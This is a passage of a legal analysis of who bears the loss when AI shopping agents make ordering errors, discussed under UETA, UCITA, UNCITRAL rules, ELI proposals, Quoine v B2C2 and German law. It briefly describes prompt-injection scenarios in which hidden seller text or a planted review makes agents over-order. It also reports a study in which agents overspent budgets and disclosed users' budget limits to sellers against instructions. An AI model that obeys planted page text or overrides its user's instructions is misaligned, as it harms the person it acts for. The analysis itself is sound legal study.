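Michigan's wording may favor the seller. The test in Michigan Legislature's *Change or error in transmission of electronic record* is whether the electronic agent provided "for the prevention or correction of the error", and it doesn't mention an opportunity. This seems to focus more on the features of the seller's system than on what the buyer had a chance to see. Retailers face similar uncertainty about consumer disclosures. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* notes that it is unclear whether a store meets its duty to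 explain things like return policies by explaining them only to an AI agent.

The trader's own agent might ask her to approve the order. If paragraph 2 is about the seller's electronic agent, that prompt would not by itself remove her right, but it would weaken her case. Stern and Greenwood write that a customer who could have corrected a purchase and chose not to has arguably ratified it. Their argument is most convincing if the trader saw the quantity. Proskauer expects that people who get used to their agents may start approving purchases without checking them. A trader who did that would struggle to convince a court that the seller should bear the loss.

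### A separate rule for software and data

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law that only Maryland and Virginia adopted, has another error rule that may suit AI agents better. Reed Smith (1999) listed the Act's subject matter as computer software, multimedia products, data and online information, so the rule would not help with printer cartridges.

The rule appears in the same part of the Code of Virginia's *Formal requirements* (2000), and PocketLaw's *Electronic error* gives the same wording for Maryland. A consumer is not bound by an unintended electronic message if it resulted from an "electronic error". An electronic error is an error in a message "created by a consumer using an information processing system", when she had no reasonable way to detect and correct the error or to avoid it. As under UETA, she must act promptly and must not have benefited.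 She must also return or destroy all copies of the information.

The UCITA rule can apply even if the consumer wasn't dealing with another person's electronic agent, and it doesn't specify who should have provided a way to correct the error. Suppose a Virginia consumer asks her AI agent for one copy of a photo editor and it orders ten. She could argue that the agent was the information processing system she used to create the order, and that nobody gave her a reasonable way to catch the mistake. The seller could reply that the agent created the order, not the consumer, or that the seller's checkout page gave her a reasonable way to catch the mistake. Her case would still be much easier to make than under UETA.

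UCITA also has a provision on contracts between two electronic agents, and it is not limited to consumers. A court may grant "appropriate relief" if the agents' operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like". This comes closer than anything in UETA to covering versions 3, 4 and 5. But it leaves the form of relief to the court, and it would apply only if the trader were buying software or data instead of cartridges.

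### No court has settled it

No known decision applies section 10 in any state, with or without an AI agent. Counsel Stack's *California § 1633.10* (1999), a page in a free legal database, lists no cases that cite California's version of the rule. Its page on attribution, *California § 1633.9* (1999), lists at least a dozen, including cases against Costco and Starbucks. Databases like this can miss decisions, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the error rule may well have produced few lawsuits, since most stores have confirmation pages and many accept returns anyway.

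A revision of UETA does not appear to be close either. The Uniform Law Commission drafted UETA under an earlier name. Its *Study Committees* lists a group on state governments' use of artificial intelligence, but none on updating UETA or on AI agents in private contracts.

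## What do UNCITRAL's rules offer when a machine does something unexpected?

UETA's error rule helps people who make mistakes while dealing with machines, but does little for people whose own machines make mistakes. UNCITRAL has a rule for each situation. Article 14 of its 2005 convention on electronic contracts covers human typing errors. Article 8 of its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting covers software that does something its user did not expect, such as ordering 1,000 cartridges when asked for 100.

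The UN General Assembly set up UNCITRAL in 1966 to bring countries' trade laws closer together. A convention is a treaty, and a country that joins must apply its text, apart from any exceptions it allows. A model law, like UETA, binds nobody until a legislature enacts it, and each legislature can change the wording.

### A typing error on someone else's website

Article 14 of the 2005 United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts covers a person who makes an "input error" in a message to another party's automated system. If the system gives her no opportunity to correct the error, she can withdraw the part of the message that contains it. To do so, she must notify the other party as soon as possible after learning of the error, and she must not have used the goods or services or received any material benefit or value from them.

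Article 14 is close to section 10(2) of UETA, and a seller can avoid either rule by adding a confirmation page. One difference is that Article 14 gives the right to the party for whom the person was acting, while UETA gives it to an "individual". If an employee mistypes her company's order, the company can withdraw it under Article 14.

In version 1 of the cartridge order, the trader typed 1,000 on the seller's website herself. She would presumably like to change the number to 100, but Article 14 lets her withdraw an error, not correct it. According to UNCITRAL's *Explanatory note on the Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications* (2006), the drafters considered allowing a buyer only to correct her error, so that she could not use a supposed typo to escape a bad bargain. They also considered letting her choose between correcting and withdrawing.

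UNCITRAL rejected both. In most legal systems, someone who makes a mistake may be able to get out of the transaction, but cannot necessarily replace it with the one she meant to make. UNCITRAL did not want to give online buyers a remedy that buyers using paper lacked. A right to correct would also have imposed costs on companies that run ordering systems, which may find it easier to cancel a recorded order than to amend it. Sellers might also have had to keep their original offers open for corrected orders.

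UNCITRAL limited withdrawal to a "portion" of the message to save as much of the contract as possible. That limit would save very little of the cartridge order. If the trader withdraws the number 1,000, the remaining order is for an unspecified number of cartridges, which is generally too vague to form a contract. The result might be different if the rest of the message revealed the right number, for instance through a note in a comments box that her budget was $5,000. If she had also ordered a desk in the same message, that purchase would normally stand.

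### Why the convention leaves out machine errors

Article 14 does not help in version 2, because the trader mistyped an instruction to her own AI agent, not a message to the seller's system. It does not help in version 3 either, because no human made an error. Under Article 12, a contract is not invalid solely because no human reviewed what the automated systems did. The effect of a machine's error otherwise depends on each country's own law.

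UNCITRAL's general view was that people should answer for errors made by systems operating on their behalf. It recognized that an exception might be fair if a system sent erroneous messages in a way its user could not reasonably have anticipated. The extent of the user's control over the software might also matter. But the right answer could vary with the facts and from country to country, so UNCITRAL preferred to let the courts develop the law.

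UNCITRAL was also worried about proof. In some countries, a party who wants to escape a contract because of a mistake must show that the other side knew or should have known about it. The explanatory note describes this as "almost impossible to demonstrate" when the other side is using an automated process. Article 14 therefore does not depend on what the seller knew. The seller bears the risk if its website offers no way to fix an error.

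The convention covers only contracts between parties with places of business in different countries, and it excludes contracts for personal, family or household purposes. That exclusion would not affect the sole trader, who is buying for her business, but it would affect a parent buying cartridges for a home printer.

As of June 2026, UNCITRAL listed 21 countries as parties to the convention, including Singapore, the Philippines and, since 2025, Thailand. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU's member states are not parties, and China and South Korea have signed but not ratified. More than 30 countries had put the convention's main provisions into their own legislation by the time UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law. An American trader who buys from an American seller can't use Article 14, but she might be able to if she bought from a seller in Singapore and Singapore law governed the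 contract.

### The exception for unexpected actions

The Model Law contains the kind of exception that UNCITRAL had earlier left to the courts. A business that uses an automated system ordinarily bears the risk of what the system does. But under Article 8, the other party to the contract "is not entitled to rely on" the system's action if both of these are true:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
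- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it

The cause of an unexpected action matters much less under UNCITRAL's Model Law than under UETA. UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law explains that Article 8 can apply when a system works as designed but produces a surprising result, as well as to programming errors, transmission errors and interference by a third party. During the drafting, someone suggested that an action is unexpected if the user, had she known about it, would have refused the contract or agreed only on fundamentally different terms. An order for ten times too many cartridges easily meets this test, but an order for the right number at $51 each instead of $50 probably does not.

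Whether an agent's action was unexpected should depend on whether the user could have expected that particular action, an approach the guide supports. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" should therefore count for less than a notice that the agent sometimes adds zeros to orders. Information about how the system works may also be relevant, but it may not be decisive if the user could not readily understand it. A seller could object that everyone knows AI agents make mistakes, so no mistake is unexpected. But Article 8 would then rarely apply to AI systems, even though UNCITRAL aimed it mainly at them and regards unpredictability as their distinguishing feature.

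Article 8 stops the seller from asserting the legal consequences of the agent's action but, unlike rescission, does not set the contract aside. If the trader has not paid, the seller cannot use the order to claim $50,000 from her. If she has already paid, she also needs a way to get her money back, and Article 8 has no rule on refunds. It does not require her to return the cartridges or to notify the seller by any deadline. She would have to rely on her country's law of restitution to recover her money, as would the seller to recover its goods.

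Article 8 also restricts only the other party. If the price of cartridges jumped to $70 just after the order, the trader might hold the seller to the sale of 1,000 at $50. Without a deadline, she could even wait to see which way prices moved before choosing. A court would probably stop her, perhaps by treating the delay as approval of the order, but it would have to look outside Article 8.

### Why countries and sellers can leave it out

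A country can enact the Model Law without Article 8. Some drafters thought existing law could already deal with unexpected actions, and that a separate rule might interfere with national contract law and established trade practices. Others thought some countries would find one useful. UNCITRAL also usually tries to apply the same law to contracts made on paper, online or through software, but Article 8 gives users of automated systems a rule of their own.

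The parties to a contract can exclude Article 8 too. UNCITRAL wanted businesses to make their own arrangements for unexpected actions, as some trading platforms do with rules for reversing erroneous trades. That is sensible when two firms negotiate an agreement, but it gives much less protection to a sole trader who buys from a website on the seller's terms. The seller can add a clause making buyers responsible for whatever their AI agents order, and unless another law makes that clause unenforceable, the sole trader loses the protection of Article 8. Section 10(2) of UETA covers far fewer errors, but a seller cannot contract out of it.

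### The cartridge order under Article 8

In version 3, the trader asked for 100 and her agent ordered 1,000 for no apparent reason. She could probably show that she had no reason to expect this, so the result depends on what the seller knew or should have known. Evidence that would undermine apparent authority, such as five years of orders for 100 or a digital record of her $5,000 limit, also helps her. But if she is a new customer and the seller regularly gets orders for 1,000, Article 8 does not help her.

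Version 4 is the easiest case. The seller hid text on its own page to make agents order 1,000, so it knew the buyer did not expect that quantity. It might argue that she should have expected prompt injection because it is a well-known danger, but a court is unlikely to accept this argument from the party that planted the text.

In version 5, a stranger planted the text in a customer review. Article 8 can apply because the guide refers to third-party interference, but the trader still has to show that the seller should have known something was wrong. A seller who had no warning can keep the sale. But if six other customers have already complained that their agents ordered ten times too many cartridges after the review appeared, a reasonable seller would check the page and ask the trader to confirm her order.

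Neither of UNCITRAL's two rules covers Version 2. Article 14 does not apply to the trader's typing error, and she can hardly call her agent's action unexpected under Article 8, because it did exactly what she had told it to do. She has to rely on her country's ordinary law of mistake, even though a person who made the same error on the seller's website might have been able to withdraw the order.

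### When the seller is also software

Suppose in version 3 the seller's software accepts the order, charges the trader's card and tells the warehouse to ship. No human at the seller sees the order until the cartridges have left. The trader needs to show what the seller knew or should have known, and UNCITRAL had considered this kind of proof almost impossible against a machine. Article 8 makes it a little easier, because she does not have to prove that anyone actually knew.

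UNCITRAL left judges to assess the state of mind of a party that uses software, because legal requirements and circumstances varied too much for a single rule. Article 8 also leaves open who has to prove what. A court could approach the seller's knowledge in at least three ways.

A court could look at what the people who designed or set up the seller's software knew and intended, much as Singapore's Court of Appeal did in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades between programs. This would rarely help the trader, since nobody who set up the software was thinking about her order. She would have a stronger case if the seller had deliberately programmed the software to accept obviously mistaken orders and ship them before anyone could complain.

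Alternatively, a court could ask what a reasonable person would have realized from the seller's records. Anyone who compared the order with her previous five would have been suspicious. But a large seller may receive thousands of orders a day, and it seems unrealistic to assume that somebody would look up each customer's history.

It is probably most sensible to ask what checks a reasonable seller of that kind would have built into its software. Comparing a new order with the customer's usual quantity does not sound difficult, at least for a seller that already keeps the data. This approach also fits UNCITRAL's principle that the law should not treat a transaction differently solely because software carried it out. If a clerk would have noticed the extra zero, the seller should not be better off for having replaced her with a program that doesn't check for such errors. If only actual alerts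 counted as knowledge of a mistake, a seller could protect itself by removing the alerts from its software.

A check on past orders still will not catch an error by a first-time customer. The seller is also likely to hold the evidence of what its software recorded, and a sole trader may have to sue before she can see it.

### Proposals that do not depend on the seller's knowledge

The European Law Institute (ELI), a private body that drafts proposals for European law, has produced texts that give the user more protection. *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) announced that ELI's members had adopted model rules for AI systems that consumers use to make contracts. The rules have no legal force unless a legislature adopts them.

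According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 of ELI's model rules means that a digital assistant's actions may not count as the consumer's if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. UNCITRAL's rules, by contrast, first attribute the action to the user and then address whether the other party can rely on it. Under ELI's approach, a parent whose assistant ordered 1,000 cartridges instead of 100 might have made no contract.

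ELI's summary of Article 22 refers to reasonable expectations but doesn't mention what the seller knew. If the seller's knowledge is irrelevant, an innocent seller could lose the sale in version 3 or version 5. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned at ELI's launch event whether the rules were fair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. She also wondered how much ELI's approach differed from agency law. ELI describes digital assistants as tools, but a rule that releases the consumer when her assistant acts outside reasonable expectations looks a lot like a limit on a representative's authority.

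ELI also tries to prevent the problem. Under Article 6, a supplier must let the consumer confirm or object to what the assistant proposes, or let her opt out. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, welcomed the rules for adding to legal certainty but warned that some obligations might be rigid enough to hold back innovation.

The sole trader is not a consumer, so these rules would not protect her. For business contracts, the European Law Institute (ELI) is working with UNCITRAL on terms that companies can put into their own agreements without waiting for legislation. The project is due to end in March 2027, according to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft published in May 2026,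 which ELI has not approved.

The draft offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". The parties can choose whichever they prefer:

- an action outside the limits or purposes set by their contract
- an action that the parties could not reasonably have expected, given the system and its purpose
- an action that departs from the settings or objectives the user gave the system

The choice of definition could change the outcome for the cartridge order. Suppose the trader and the seller have a long-term agreement that limits automated orders to 200 cartridges. If they chose the definition based on the contract's limits, the order for 1,000 would be unexpected in version 3 and even in version 2, where the trader mistyped the number. But in version 2 she might owe the seller compensation, because another draft term requires each party to make its system's settings match the contract.

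If they chose the definition based on the user's settings, version 2 would not qualify, because the agent did what she typed. Versions 3 and 5 would, because the agent departed from her instruction to order 100. Under this definition, the seller bears the risk that the agent will depart from an instruction the seller could not see.

The draft also offers four possible consequences. The simplest is that an unexpected outcome does not bind the user. Another lets her either accept the outcome or reject it by giving prompt notice. A stricter version makes her bear the consequences if she fails to give prompt notice, which would stop her from waiting to see what happens to the price. The weakest lets her object and ask the seller to review the order with her, but releases her only if the seller agrees. None of the four depends on whether the seller knew or should have known about the problem.

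A seller might accept such terms from a regular customer, particularly if it uses AI agents itself and worries about their mistakes. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner note that a framework agreement is a poor choice for a single transaction because of its cost. An online marketplace could instead include the terms in the rules that all its users accept. The trader would still need to check which agent she used, because the parties can limit the agreement to particular systems. Under one option, a user who switches to a system the agreement doesn't cover bears the effects of its actions and may lose the right to object to unexpected ones.

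### What has become law so far

It is unclear whether any country has enacted the Model Law. In their May 2026 draft, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner wrote that legislation on automated contracting would probably take time because legislators had other priorities. If a country does enact the Model Law, a buyer still has to check whether its legislature included Article 8.

The European Union has considered using the Model Law but is currently working on voluntary terms. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, reported that the European Commission was mainly weighing whether to bring the Model Law into EU law or issue recommendations and voluntary contract terms. The Commission then published several studies and set up an expert group.

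According to the European Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*, the group started work in July 2026 and is helping to develop model contract terms and guidance on choosing an AI contracting system. The Commission has scheduled public webinars on both for December 9 and 10, 2026, and ELI will speak at the one on contract terms.

Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act* reports that the Commission's review of EU consumer law seems to favor targeted additions to existing rules over a separate law on automated contracting. Freshfields thinks the main consumer directives are already fairly well prepared because they do not depend on a particular technology. But a small firm in Europe whose AI agent orders ten times too many cartridges gets no new right from any of this work. Unless its contract with the seller covers the problem, it has to rely on national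 law.

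## When does the ordinary law of mistake release the user?

In version 3 of the cartridge order, where the agent turned 100 into 1,000, the sole trader will usually have to rely on the general law of mistake, which courts developed for misprinted prices and bids with addition errors. Her mistake is unilateral, meaning that only one side made it, because the seller meant to sell exactly what the order said.

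Courts are wary of releasing a buyer for a unilateral mistake, because sellers couldn't safely ship goods if a buyer's private error were enough to cancel the sale. American and Singapore courts therefore look closely at what the seller knew. German courts release the buyer more readily but make her pay for the losses she causes.

### The American test

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, another of the American Law Institute's summaries of the common law, gives the usual American test in section 153. The trader can avoid the contract if:

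- she was mistaken, at the time of the contract, about a basic assumption on which she made it
- the mistake has a material effect on the exchange, to her disadvantage
- either enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or the seller had reason to know of the mistake or caused it through its own fault
- she does not bear the risk of the mistake under section 154

Under the Restatement, a mistake is a belief that doesn't match the facts when the parties make the contract, so a wrong prediction does not count. The trader had a false belief about an existing order, even though she had never seen it, because the order was already for 1,000 when the seller accepted it and she believed it was for 100. The seller could argue that she merely predicted that her agent would follow its instructions, but she was also wrong about what the order contained. Her case would be weaker if she had told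 the agent to buy "enough cartridges for the year", because she would have had no particular number to be wrong about.

The effect is clearly material even if $50 is a fair price for each cartridge, because she owes $45,000 more than she intended, for goods she can't use.

Her past orders or a digital record of her spending limit could again show that the seller had reason to know of the mistake. The seller may also have caused the mistake. Suppose its product page gives the price per cartridge in one place and per box of ten in another, and the agent confuses the two. The seller could be at fault for that mistake even if it never meant to mislead anyone.

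If she is a new customer and the page is clear, she has to show that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, which here depends mainly on how harsh the result would be. If she could resell the 900 spare cartridges for $30 each, she would lose $18,000, which might ruin a sole trader but would matter little to a large company. A court would also consider the seller's position. A seller who hears about the error before shipping loses little more than an unexpectedly large sale, while one who has already turned away other customers has a better reason to insist on the contract.

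*Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001) shows that a buyer or seller can succeed on this ground. A newspaper advertised a dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995, and a customer tried to buy it at the lower price. The California Supreme Court let the dealer out of the contract even though the customer had no reason to know about the error. The dealer, like the trader, had given the right figure to someone else, who got it wrong. But the dealer stood to lose $12,000 and get nothing for it, whereas the trader would at least have 900 cartridges to sell.

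The dealer had also failed to proofread the advertisement. Under section 157, carelessness does not prevent relief unless it amounts to a failure to act in good faith and in accordance with reasonable standards of fair dealing. This rule also helps the trader in version 2, who mistyped the instruction to her agent.

### Does using an unreliable agent mean accepting its mistakes?

The seller's best argument may be that anyone who lets an AI agent shop for her accepts the risk that it will get something wrong. Under section 154, the user can bear the risk of a mistake in three ways.

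The user may have agreed to bear the risk of her agent's mistake. A term in the seller's conditions making buyers responsible for their agents' orders could have this effect. A warning in the agent provider's terms that "AI can make mistakes" is different because the seller is not a party to that contract, but the warning may be evidence of what the user knew.

The trader also bears the risk if she knew that she had only limited knowledge of the relevant facts and went ahead anyway. Someone who buys a locked suitcase at an auction, for example, cannot complain that it turns out to be empty. The trader's case is different because she thought the quantity was 100 and did not regard it as unknown. The seller could object that she knew she would not see the order, but an employer also knows that clerks make typing errors, and that general knowledge doesn't mean it has accepted the consequences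 of every one.

This answer becomes less convincing as errors become more common. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes a study in which AI agents shopped for a mobile phone. In 10% of cases they paid substantially more than the user's maximum budget, and the rate rose toward 20% when the budget was in the middle of the range. Some paid more than the retail price despite having information about the true price. The agents also routinely revealed their users' budget limits to sellers after being told not to. A user who knew this and let such an agent make one purchase a week should expect it to overspend about five times a year. By the third or fourth time, she could hardly say she had assumed it would stay within budget.

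But these figures do not show how often agents get quantities wrong by a factor of ten. The 43% failure rate in Visa's shopping test doesn't show this either, because it includes trips that ended with no purchase. A rate measured on one agent and one task is also weak evidence about other agents or tasks, and agents have been improving quickly. A court should ask how often this agent made this sort of error, and whether the trader knew of it.

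Finally, a court can assign the risk to the trader because it is reasonable to do so. It would probably consider who could have prevented the error most easily. If she could have capped the agent's spending in a minute but did not, she has a weak case against a seller who did not notice the error. If the agent had no such control, she is less to blame, but the seller is still innocent.

Some theories of AI contracting would put nearly all of the risk on the user. Gilbert + Tobin quote Oliver's argument that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is making an "open offer" to deal on whatever terms the program offers. This view is attractive partly because courts need not work out what a program believed or intended. Taken literally, though, it would bind the trader even if the seller knew that she wanted 100. Courts can also avoid that question without going so far, by treating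 the agent's order as the trader's own and then considering what the trader herself believed, as they would if a newspaper had misprinted her advertisement.

Using an agent should therefore count as accepting the risk of ordinary disappointments, such as a poor choice of brand or a price a few dollars too high. It is much less clear that the user should also be taken to accept the risk of an order for ten times the right quantity, particularly when the seller had reason to suspect a mistake.

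### Two programs and a price 250 times too high

The fullest judicial discussion of mistakes between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market-maker, constantly placing orders so that other people would have someone to trade with. Its software based its prices on those of other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this software to match, so the software lost its price data and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody got a warning because the alert for such failures was switched off.

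Over the next six days the remaining orders dwindled. On April 19 the exchange's system, working from the few orders left, calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine no longer had enough collateral. It automatically bought ether on their behalf, at the best price available, to repay the loans.

The best price available came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally worked out a price from the 20 best orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had given the software a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that it could keep running when there were too few orders. In 13 trades (the dissenting judge refers instead to seven of B2C2's orders), B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. One of the two customers, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account.

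At 6:15 the next morning Boonen e-mailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. B2C2 sued, relying on a term in Quoine's user agreement that made a completed order irreversible. Quoine had posted a notice on its website saying that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the notice was not part of the agreement. Quoine therefore had to argue, among other things, that the trades were void or voidable because its two customers had made them by mistake.

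Singapore has two rules on unilateral mistake. Under the common-law rule, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. Under the rule in equity, a more flexible body of law, a contract is voidable if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. English courts appear to recognize only the first rule.

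The judges upheld the trades by four to one. The majority thought the customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, or at least stop trading if it did not, and that this was not a mistake about a term. The customers had never named a price, because their orders were for the best price available, and both sides' programs had worked as written. The majority compared this to *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an English case in which an employee settled a shipping claim after getting an unloading date wrong. The other side noticed and kept quiet, but the settlement was still binding because the date was only a reason for the deal, not one of its terms.

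Even if there had been a mistake of the right kind, B2C2 did not know about it. No human on either side knew of the trades as they happened, so the majority looked at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he had set the fallback price knowing, or with reason to know, that only a mistaken person would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. The relevant period ran from when he wrote the program until the programs made the contracts, so that nobody could discover a problem and profit from it by letting the software run. Boonen had wanted to keep his software working and protect his firm in unusual conditions. His e-mail did not count against him because he sent it after the trades.

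Since the contracts were valid, B2C2 had not been unjustly enriched, and Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing the trades. B2C2 was entitled to the proceeds, but it lost its claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to hand over the bitcoin, because the price had risen so much since 2017, and had left damages for a later hearing.

Jonathan Mance, a retired UK Supreme Court judge sitting in Singapore, dissented. He agreed that the customers had not misunderstood a term, but would have let Quoine cancel the trades under the rules of equity. He thought the court should have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and market conditions. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did. Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that people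 who use them have not agreed to accept whatever happens when they break down.

Quoine's carelessness did not change his conclusion. He cited an American case, *De Paola v. City of New York* (1977), for the view that negligence does not matter if the other side has not materially changed its position and no third party's rights are at stake. He would also have made the trades voidable rather than void, so that anyone who had bought the bitcoin from B2C2 in good faith could keep it.

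Mance's result seems fairer on these facts, because B2C2 would have lost only a windfall. But the majority had a good reason to worry about hindsight. Traders on an automated exchange act on each completed trade within moments, and they need to know whether it will stand. Quoine could have put a right to cancel extreme trades into its contract, but did not do so effectively. The need for immediate certainty has less force when a shop sells printer cartridges, since the goods may sit in the warehouse for a day before anyone ships them.

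### The cartridge order in Singapore

The trader in version 3 is better placed than Quoine's customers in one respect, because she named a quantity, which is a term of the contract. The seller might reply that her real mistake was assuming her agent would work properly, but the difference between 100 and 1,000 looks much more like a misprint than like the mistake about the unloading date in *Statoil*.

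She would probably still lose under the majority's approach if the seller's software accepted the order automatically. Whoever set up that software allowed orders for 1,000 because some customers want that many, so they could not have thought that only a mistaken buyer would place one. Her five years of smaller orders would help only if a person at the seller noticed the discrepancy before the software accepted. If that person said nothing, the contract would be void.

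Mance's approach would help her if she were a regular customer, but it would do little for a new one. Unlike a price 250 times the market rate, an order for 1,000 cartridges looks wrong only to someone who knows the buyer.

### Why the programmer test suits some software better than others

The majority in *Quoine* relied heavily on both sides' software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Boonen could have worked out in advance what his program would do in an empty market, because he had written the instruction. So it made some sense to judge what B2C2 knew by what Boonen knew.

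A developer trains a language model on a vast amount of text, another company may build a shopping agent around it, and the user types a request. None of them writes an instruction telling the model how many cartridges to buy, and the same request can lead to different orders on different days. Cheong and Zou (2025), in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, point out that the businesses that deploy the system, the people who use it and even its developers may be unable to explain a particular result.

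It is therefore hard to say who the programmer is. If the seller uses a sales agent built on a language model, the engineers who trained the model have never heard of the seller or the trader. The employee who set up the agent may have written only "be polite and accept reasonable orders". If courts look for a human who foresaw this kind of mistake, they will almost never find one, and a business could escape the law of mistake by letting AI handle its sales. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had raised this objection to the trial judgment in *Quoine*, which involved much simpler software. The majority answered that a programmer only needs to foresee the type of mistake. That test works for a person who chooses a fallback price, but much less well for one who writes a general instruction.

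A language model might write "this quantity looks like a typo" and then accept the order. Under the programmer test, that note would not count as the seller's knowledge unless a human read it. If a sales clerk had written it, a court would very likely treat the seller as knowing what the clerk knew.

It is also less useful to ask whether a language model worked "as programmed". In *Quoine* the judges could compare what each program did with its code, but when a language model adds a zero, there is no line of code about zeros to check it against. It makes more sense to compare what the agent did with the user's instruction, and by that standard the agent in version 3 plainly went wrong.

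The Singapore Court of Appeal limited its test to deterministic programs, so a future court is free to choose a different test for other programs. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, expected the law to develop when a computer could "be said to have a mind of its own". Cheong and Zou describe several proposals, including one by Harsimar Dhanoa, who compares the programmer to a lawyer acting for a client. Dhanoa would focus on what the client knew, including when it chose and deployed the software. In version 3, a court would then look at what the seller's managers knew instead of what its software engineers knew. The managers probably knew nothing about the order, but they may have known that their system never checked for unusual quantities.

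Vincent Ooi would make whoever deploys the software bear the risk of its failures, unless the mistake was so obvious that it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit it. Under his rule, the trader would be bound if she were a new customer and probably released if the seller could see her order history. His rule is close to the American rule on reason to know and to Article 8 of the Model Law. It is easier to apply to a language model than the programmer test because nobody has to explain why the agent added the zero.

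Cheong and Zou prefer to rely on unconscionability, though not in its traditional form. Courts of equity usually require that one party was under a serious disadvantage and that the other exploited it. In Singapore the disadvantage must be an infirmity that acutely affects a person's ability to look after her own interests, and a competent business owner with a faulty agent has no such infirmity. Cheong and Zou see more promise in two statutes. The Australian Consumer Law can apply to a "system of conduct", and section 2-302 of the US Uniform Commercial Code lets courts weigh an unfair bargaining process together with unfair terms, so that more unfairness in one can make up for less in the other.

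Either statute might work against a seller that designs its store to profit from agents' errors, but they don't do much for the trader in version 3. Her problem is that she has too many cartridges. The seller did nothing to her, and $50 is a fair price for a cartridge.

### Germany releases the buyer but makes her pay

German courts need not answer most of these questions about knowledge, because a mistaken party can get relief even if the other side did not know about the error and had no way of noticing it. Section 119 of the Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*) lets a person avoid a declaration, such as an order or an acceptance, if she did not mean to make one with that content and would not have made it had she understood the situation. Section 120 extends this to a declaration that "the person or facility used for the communication" has passed on incorrectly.

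The Federal Court of Justice applied these rules to software on January 26, 2005 (VIII ZR 79/04). Ackermann (2013) recounts that an employee of an online shop entered a price of €2,650 for a laptop, and the shop's software changed it to €245 while copying it to the website. A customer ordered at that price, and the shop's system automatically sent an e-mail that amounted to an acceptance. The shop delivered the laptop a few days later with an invoice for €245. The court allowed the shop to avoid the sale. It saw no difference between a person mistyping a price and faulty software altering it, and held that the original error still affected the automatic acceptance.

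Ackermann agrees with the result but finds the reasoning vague. Nobody at the shop had any belief about the price when the system sent the acceptance, so nobody was mistaken then. He thinks the court was in effect treating the earlier error in entering the price as the shop's own. In his view, people who divide work among employees and machines should be neither better nor worse off than someone who does it all herself. They should keep the right to avoid a contract for ordinary errors but bear any extra risk from how they organize the work, such as errors made when several people copy from one another.

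A seller could use this principle against the trader. If she had ordered the cartridges herself, no agent would have added a zero, so the error came from how she organized her business. But section 120 already gives relief for errors by messengers, and those errors also affect only people who choose to use a messenger. An agent that receives "100" and sends "1,000" looks a lot like a messenger who garbles the message.

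It looks less like one if it has some freedom to decide. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice dealt with another tenfold error, in the terms of some gold warrants, which are tradable rights linked to the price of gold. An employee of the issuer forgot to enter a ratio, and staff at another firm filled in 1, the ratio for silver, instead of 0.1, the ratio for gold. The court refused relief because the staff had typed what they meant to type and were wrong only in their reason for it, which German law calls an error of motive. Ackermann infers that the issuer could have avoided the terms if the same figure had been a typing error.

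This distinction is difficult to apply to a language model. If the trader's agent received "100" and produced "1,000" for no apparent reason, a court could treat the order as a garbled message. If, judging by its records, the agent chose 1,000 to get a bulk discount, the seller could call this an error of motive. She told it to buy 100 in both cases, so it would be odd for her rights to depend on what the agent wrote about its choice. A court could avoid that result by comparing the order with her instruction. Version 2 is simpler because she made an ordinary typing error herself and the agent passed it on.

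She has to act promptly once she discovers the error, but she does not need to use legal language. A judgment of OLG Düsseldorf, a regional appeal court, records the reasoning that a shop had avoided a sale by "cancelling" the order because of a "system error". According to that reasoning, this was enough because the customer could see that the price was far too low, and it did not matter whether someone had keyed in the wrong price or a technical fault had altered it.

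In return, she must compensate the seller for losses it suffered by relying on the order. Section 122, as translated in Smits, caps the compensation at what the seller would have gained from a valid contract. Suppose the seller spent $600 on shipping and turned away another customer who would have brought it $8,000 in profit. If it would have made $10,000 on the trader's order, it can claim the full $8,600. If it would have made only $5,000, it can claim at most $5,000.

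She owes nothing if the seller knew or should have known about the error. Her five years of orders for 100 would therefore still help her in Germany, but by sparing her from compensating the seller. A new customer whose agent added a zero could also get out of the contract, and would usually owe much less than $45,000 in compensation.

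## What if someone manipulated the agent?

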